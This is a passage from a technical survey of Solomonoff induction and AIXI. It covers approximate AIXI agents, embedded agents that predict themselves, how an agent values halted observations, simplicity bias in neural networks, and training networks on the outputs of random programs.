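| Four-cell maze | 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Tiger behind one of two doors | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Tiger, with a chair to get up from | 50,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses, random opponent | 500,000 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
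| Rock-paper-scissors, biased opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The agent matched or beat two earlier general-purpose learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every problem where a comparison was possible. Replacing the tree search with a much simpler planner made little difference on most problems, which suggests that learning a good model mattered more than the choice of planner. The exception was the tiger problem with the chair, in which the agent can listen for the tiger only while seated and open a door only while standing. The simple planner averaged −0.97 on that problem.

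A ninth test used a version of Pacman with about 10^60 states, in which the agent saw only nearby walls and whatever was in its line of sight. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

The results show that a simplicity-weighted mixture can support a working agent, but they are weak evidence about AIXI itself. Suffix trees are a tiny part of the space of programs, and Veness and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to expect their agent to handle real images or sound. The agent also didn't decide for itself when to explore, because planning far enough ahead would have taken too much computation. In Pacman it acted almost entirely at random at first and still took 37% of its actions at random after 100,000 cycles.

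### Agents inside the world they predict

AIXI treats itself as separate from its environment. It considers only computable environments, and because AIXI is incomputable, these don't include any environment that contains another AIXI. Two AIXI agents that interact are therefore not guaranteed to learn to predict each other.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) proposes agents whose hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent itself. Such an agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Its predictions converge if the true universe is among its hypotheses, a condition known as a grain of truth. To meet this condition, the paper uses a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. The oracle avoids the contradictions of diagonal arguments by answering at random where any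 definite answer would be wrong. The resulting hypotheses include all computable universes, as well as universes that contain other agents of the same kind.

The change affects decisions because the agent's own action becomes evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed always does better by defecting. An embedded agent that expects the other to match its choice with probability p expects 3p from cooperating and 5 − 4p from defecting, so it cooperates if p is above 5/7, as it does with an exact copy, where p is 1.

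A simplicity prior favours universes whose agents resemble each other. If two agents each take 1,000 bits to describe, describing both takes 2,000 bits when they are unrelated, but little more than 1,000 when they are identical. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under a Solomonoff prior over universes, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

Evidential and causal decision theorists have long disagreed about whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence in this way, and the mathematics doesn't settle the dispute. Embedding doesn't solve the problem of exploration either. The main convergence result is that the agents approach an equilibrium in which each responds almost optimally to its own beliefs, but those beliefs can still be wrong about actions that no agent tries.

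### Putting a value on missing probability

A predictor can rescale Solomonoff's prior to make up for the probability lost to programs that stop producing output, but an agent has to decide how good or bad it is for the observations to stop. AIXI's usual definition counts no reward after that point, which amounts to treating the missing probability as a chance of death.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) illustrates this with an environment that offers two actions. The first gives 1 point every time. The second gives 2 points, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the environment stops before giving them. Rewards in the first cycle are weighted by 1/2, and the weight halves with each later cycle. Always taking the first action is worth 1, and always taking the second is worth 2/3.

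Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability corresponds to death. It may mean instead that some hypotheses have stopped making predictions, leaving the agent ignorant of what comes next. The agent then considers every way of distributing the missing probability over possible futures, and they evaluate each action by the worst case. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst future gives no reward, and the result is the same as for death. But in their example the lowest reward is 1, so the worst future still gives 1 point per cycle. The second action is then worth 4/3, and the agent prefers it.

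The two readings also differ when rewards are negative. An agent that expects only punishment gains by dying, and Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work in which such agents become suicidal. Under the worst-case reading, the agent gains nothing if its observations stop, because it assumes that the lowest reward will follow.

Wyeth and Hutter use the same mathematics to give AIXI goals other than reward, by assigning a utility to each possible history. Some goals have no best policy. For example, if the agent can act only once and gets 1 − 1/t for acting in cycle t, waiting another cycle is always better. They therefore require utilities to be continuous, so that events in the distant future can make only a small difference. For suitable non-negative utilities, a program can approach the worst-case value from below. This isn't generally possible for the value under the death reading when rewards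 can be negative. Assuming the worst therefore has a computational advantage, but Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify it. They suggest looking for a principled way to rescale the probabilities instead.

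## Neural networks as approximate simplicity learners

Most learning systems in use today are neural networks, which are usually trained without listing programs or explicitly penalising description length. A large network often has more adjustable weights than training examples, so it could fit almost any set of labels. Nearly all the functions that fit the examples are wrong about most other cases, yet trained networks usually do well on those cases. Compression bounds guarantee that a network with a short description will generalise, but they don't explain why training finds such a network.

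A neural network might follow Occam's razor because of its design, if even random weights tend to produce simple functions. It might also learn to do so from its training data, if training can make it predict roughly as Solomonoff's prior M would. Either could be true without the other, and the two claims need different evidence.

### What random weights compute

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied functions that take seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and return 0 or 1. There are 128 possible input combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 output bits, and there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, such functions. Before any training, they drew random weights 100 million times for a network with ten layers of 40 neurons and recorded which function each draw computed.

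Since K is incomputable, they measured the complexity of each 128-bit string with a Lempel-Ziv method, which roughly counts the new patterns that appear as one reads the string from left to right. The probability of a function f turned out to have an upper limit that falls exponentially with its measured complexity C(f):

P(f) ≲ 2^(−a·C(f) + b),

where a and b are constants. This resembles Levin's coding theorem, with random weights in place of random programs.

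A bias towards simple functions could exist without being the reason that networks generalise. Mingard and colleagues tested this by varying the bias, which earlier studies had mostly been unable to do. They used tanh networks, in which a wider spread of random initial weights weakens the bias. They trained networks with a spread of 1 and a spread of 8 until they got 64 of the 128 inputs right, then tested them on the other 64, starting from 1,000 different sets of random weights. The networks with the weaker bias made considerably more errors on simple target functions, and both kinds did badly on very complex ones. A learner that chose at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

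The networks that did worse were still strongly biased toward simple functions. Their simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. This bias wasn't enough because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If a function's probability halves only with every second bit, a function of complexity 100 is 2^40 times less probable than one of complexity 20, but there are 2^80 times as many functions of complexity 100, so as a group they are 2^40 times more probable. If the probability halves with every bit, as Solomonoff's weights do, the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity is about equally probable. The networks with a spread of 1 came close to this balance.

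Gradient descent seems to have added little to the bias toward simplicity. Mingard and colleagues took the probability that an untrained network computes a function at a given level of complexity and multiplied it by a measure of how well functions at that level fit the data. The product predicted the main trends in what the trained networks learned.

This is good evidence that a simplicity bias can matter, but the setting is very small. A wider spread of weights also makes a network's output more chaotic, so the experiment may have changed more than the preference for simplicity. The Lempel-Ziv measure misses patterns that only a more sophisticated program would find. Mingard and colleagues distinguish why large networks generalise at all from why one working design does better than another, and they address only the first question.

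### Simple functions that random weights rarely produce

The formula for P(f) gives only an upper limit, and a simple function's probability can be far below it. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (Alaskandarani and Dingle, 2022) reports that complex outputs were rare in all four data sets it examined, but so were many simple ones. The data sets included the shapes of folded RNA molecules and curves drawn from polynomials with random coefficients.

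They measured the effect by taking two outputs at a time and guessing that the simpler one was more probable. The guess was right 78% to 82% of the time when they drew outputs in proportion to their probability, and 63% to 80% of the time when they drew evenly from the list of observed outputs, so that rare ones came up as often as common ones. A random guess would be right half the time.

On a universal machine, a simple output can't be this improbable, because its shortest program alone gives it a high probability. A less powerful process may need a long input to produce the same output, or may be unable to produce it. Alaskandarani and Dingle consider this a more serious problem for applications than the choice of reference machine, because it doesn't diminish as the outputs become more complex.

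A feedforward network with a fixed number of layers is less powerful than a universal machine, and Alaskandarani and Dingle note that the same pattern appears in machine learning. The evidence from random weights therefore supports only half of the comparison with M. Random weights rarely produce a complex function, but they may produce some simple functions just as rarely. If the true function is one of these, the network will be biased against it.

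### Volume in place of program length

Random weights favour simple functions partly because many settings of the weights compute the same function. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that, in a wide network, functions that a much narrower network could compute take up a disproportionately large share of the possible weight settings. This can happen because, if the connections leaving the surplus neurons have weight zero, the weights entering those neurons can take any value without changing the output. Drawing random weights until a network fits the training data is therefore more likely to produce a function that a narrow network can compute.

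Small networks can directly encode small logic circuits, but a narrow network is not the same as a short program. Ebtekar and colleagues say it is unknown whether the bias extends to all short programs, or what it implies for gradient descent. They also cite a result by Jacot that, under certain assumptions, relates a measure of the size of a network's weights to the size of the smallest circuit for the same function. It is also unclear whether practical training methods make this measure small.

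Troiani and Murfet's *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) connects the volume of weight settings to program length more directly. It uses singular learning theory, which studies models where many parameter settings make the same predictions. The theory's learning coefficient, λ, measures how fast the volume of nearly optimal settings shrinks as the standard for "nearly optimal" tightens, so a small λ means many settings are nearly as good as the best. In a model without such redundancy, λ is half the number of parameters.

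Suppose the data are n independent observations from one source. Under certain technical conditions, and leaving out a small term that can only lower the limit, Troiani and Murfet's result is

−log M(data) ≤ n·L + λ·log n + a term that stays bounded as n grows,

where L is the average log loss of the best parameters on the data. If λ is half the number of parameters, this gives Rissanen's charge of ½·k·log n bits for k parameters. For a model with 1,000 parameters and no redundancy, the charge after a million observations is about 9,966 bits. If redundancy lowers λ to 50, it is about 997.

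The proof constructs a program that picks random parameters and prints data from the resulting model. The program can't write down infinitely many digits of a parameter, so it starts with a coarse region of possible values and narrows it as it prints more observations. The probability that it prints any given data is within a factor of about 5.2 of the average over all parameter settings. M includes this program, so the bound follows from dominance.

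The result shows that a large volume of good settings implies a high weight under M, up to a constant that covers the description of the model. It doesn't show the reverse, and the results on rare simple outputs suggest that a pattern with a very short program may still correspond to a tiny volume of a network's weight space.

### Training on the outputs of random programs

M is incomputable, but sampling from it only requires feeding random bits to a universal machine and recording what it prints. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained networks on such samples. Log loss on a large sample is lowest for a predictor whose probabilities match the distribution that generated the sample, so if each training sequence comes from a randomly chosen program, the best predictor is a mixture over programs. A network that reached this optimum would learn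 in context, adapting to each new sequence as it read it without changing its weights.

The samples must come from a limited version of M, because some programs never stop. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that as the limits on program length, running time and output length loosen and the number of samples grows, the frequencies in the data converge to Solomonoff's rescaled prior. The network itself converges only if it can represent that prior and training finds the right weights, assumptions the researchers call unrealistic.

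In the experiments, the programs were written in a language with seven instructions and ran for at most 1,000 steps. Each network trained on 64 million sequences of up to 256 symbols. Larger networks predicted better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. All the networks had a lower loss than a benchmark based on the length of the program that generated each sequence, not counting useless instructions. The networks couldn't see this program. However, the benchmark is loose, so beating it doesn't show how close the networks came to M.

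In a separate experiment, Grau-Moya and colleagues generated data from random suffix trees, for which the best possible predictor is context-tree weighting, the method used in Monte Carlo AIXI. The largest transformer and the largest LSTM (an older kind of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time) both matched it almost exactly. Networks can therefore learn to predict like a Bayesian mixture, at least when the mixture is fairly simple.

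The networks performed worse outside their training conditions. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the transformers predicted poorly, while the LSTMs did better. Transformers trained on random programs did slightly better than chance on a set of algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the networks share M's universality.

Putnam's argument shows that neural networks can't fully share Solomonoff induction's ability to learn every computable sequence. A trained network is a computable predictor, so there is a computable sequence that it always predicts wrongly. A program can generate this sequence by running the network and outputting the bit it rates less likely at each step. That program may even be fairly short. If the training data come from a random-program generator with a fixed seed, the training script and the seed are enough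 to reproduce the network, however many weights it has.

### How the loss rewards simple rules

Training on next-symbol log loss favours rules that are both accurate and quick to learn within a sequence. Suppose a network's total loss on 100 symbols is 30 bits, and its loss settles at 0.1 bits per symbol once it has learned the pattern. About 10 of the 30 bits come from the errors that remain after learning. The other 20 come from predictions the network made before it learned the pattern, and they play the same role as the length of the hypothesis in a two-part code.

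Reducing the total over many training sequences therefore reduces both error and a kind of complexity. This complexity is relative to the information the network already has, which for a pretrained network includes its weights. A rule that was common in training takes few bits to recognise, even if its shortest program is long, while an unfamiliar rule with a short program may take many.

### Letting the generator learn too

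Most short random programs print something trivial, so a network trained on them spends much of its time on sequences with little to learn. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, added a second network, the generator, that learns which programs to write. Both networks start with random weights. In each round, the generator proposes programs, a universal machine runs them, and the first network trains to predict the output. The machine also runs mutated versions of earlier successful programs.

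The researchers first considered rewarding the generator for sequences that the learner found hard to predict, but random bytes are as hard to predict as any sequence and contain nothing to learn. They chose instead to reward a program if learning from its output would change the learner's weights in a similar direction to the learner's recent progress. A sequence the learner had already mastered would hardly change the weights, and the changes caused by random noise wouldn't match that direction.

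Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on text, images, speech, music and DNA without training it on any of them. Its predictions improved steadily with more computation. A network trained on programs in the same language, drawn from a fixed prior favouring short programs, improved much more slowly. The generator wrote programs for Fibonacci and cubic sequences by round 512. The researchers found no program for either sequence among 164 million drawn from the fixed prior.

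The learner also picked up new tasks from examples in its context. It reached almost 100% accuracy on reversing strings. When adding two numbers, it began to predict the last four binary digits correctly after about four examples, and the first four after about eight. The network trained on the fixed prior showed little sign of such learning. Training on sequences from artificial grammars worked better than self-play on text and code but worse on images, music and speech.

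These networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, so the results may not carry over to large ones. The experiment also relied on some natural data, because the researchers used text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. The fixed prior was closer to Solomonoff's weights but did worse than weights changed to suit the learner, so the experiment doesn't support weighting programs by length alone. Dominance limits the fixed prior's disadvantage to a constant, but when training is limited, a large constant can mean that the network never sees a pattern it would otherwise have learned.

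### What a close approximation can miss

Even a network trained on exactly the right mixture will not match it perfectly. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask how much of M's guarantee survives. They suppose that a predictor's expected log loss, averaged over sources in proportion to their weight in the mixture, is at most η bits higher than the mixture's own. For a source of K bits, the total squared error is then at most of the order of

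K + η·2^K.

The second term accounts for imperfect training, and it can be huge even if η is tiny. Suppose a sequence has a 20-bit program and its opening has probability about 2^−20 under the mixture. We change the predictor so that, after this opening, it treats the next 10,485 symbols as coin flips. This raises the average loss by at most 0.01 bits, because almost no sequence begins that way. But on the sequence in question, the change adds 5,242 to the total squared error, which would be at most 13.9 for the exact mixture.

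Li and Teng prove that errors of this order are possible for infinitely many sources, but that the average excess error over all sources, weighted as in training, is only of the order of η. A predictor can therefore have an excellent average score and still fail badly on rare tasks. If tasks are at most C times as common in use as in training, the error is of the order of log C + C·η. This is a reason to add examples of important but rare tasks to the training data, since that lowers C.

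The example uses a predictor designed to fail on one sequence. A network trained in practice may spread its errors differently, and the theorem doesn't predict which rare tasks a given network will get wrong.

### When "approximates" says something

Sterkenburg's objection that every computable method approximates Solomonoff's prior on some machine also applies to neural networks. So a language model would approximate Solomonoff induction in this sense even if it predicted badly.

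The claim that a neural network approximates a simplicity learner is more informative if it includes a limit on the error and a specific machine, chosen before anyone looks at the network. Grau-Moya and colleagues name their machine and compare the networks' losses with a fixed benchmark. Li and Teng show that the kind of error matters too, because a small average error allows large errors on particular sources. There is no obvious machine to name for a language model trained on web text, and the model's designers didn't choose one.

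*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) argues that the usual training objective can't by itself produce an approximation of Solomonoff's prior. It disputes, among other claims, Wan and Mei's claim that ordinary next-token training does so. The objective rewards a model for matching the distribution of its training text. If that distribution isn't a mixture of programs weighted by length, then neither is the best possible model. More computation brings the model closer to the text's distribution but doesn't change the distribution itself.

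Grau-Moya and colleagues rely on the same fact. They can train a network to approximate M because they supply samples from M, whereas web text comes with no such guarantee. But Zenil and colleagues' argument applies to a perfect fit to the whole distribution, and real training data are finite. Many networks fit the same text about equally well but differ on text outside the training data. Mingard and colleagues' evidence is relevant here because the training objective doesn't determine which of these networks training produces, so the bias of the network's design can. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network may learn algorithms internally, and deny only that the training objective is enough to explain it.

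Ebtekar and colleagues read the evidence more favourably, though they call it preliminary. They cite several groups, including Goldblum and colleagues, who explain results in practical networks by a bias towards simplicity, in the sense of universal computation. They also cite arguments that in-context learning resembles Bayesian inference, or even Solomonoff induction.

### Measuring the difference

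Zenil and colleagues also tested how well 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, predicted sequences of digits generated by a fixed class of 177,591 programs. They compared each model's log loss with that of a Krichevsky-Trofimov code, a simple method that, like Laplace's rule, predicts symbols from how often they have occurred so far. The log loss of a mixture that gives this code a weight of 1/10 never exceeds the code's own by more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits.

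After 24 symbols, every model was further behind than that, with gaps of 4.5 to 128 bits and a median of 36.5. On 256-symbol sequences, the gap levelled off at 7 to 13 bits for the three models closest to the limit but kept growing for others.

The choice of 1/10 affects how to read these figures. A mixture that gave the code a weight of 1/8192 could trail it by 13 bits, so the three best models behaved as a mixture might. The models that kept falling further behind the code are better evidence for the critics, since any mixture containing the code would eventually stop doing so. But 256 symbols may be too few for that to show, and the researchers tested fairly small models, some of them stored with fewer than two bits per weight. The researchers exempt some newer systems, naming Fable and Astra, which they describe as no longer purely statistical because they also construct explicit models.

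The comparison with a frequency code can expose a poor mixture, but a good frequency counter would pass it without finding any programs. A more direct test would use sequences that have short programs but whose counts of symbols and short blocks look random. On a binary sequence of this kind with a 20-bit program, a predictor that relies on these counts will lose about 1,000 bits over the first 1,000 symbols, while a mixture that weights programs by length will lose at most about 20. If the programs were longer but the sequences had the same statistics, the mixture's total loss should level off about one bit higher for each extra bit of program.

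The test would need several reference machines, chosen before anyone saw the results, and sequences that were not in the training data. It should exclude the output of cryptographic generators, because no practical learner can find those programs, so a failure there wouldn't count against networks in particular. A model that can write and run code should be tested both with and without that ability. If its loss levelled off only when it could run code, the search for programs would be happening in the code it wrote, not in its next-token predictions.
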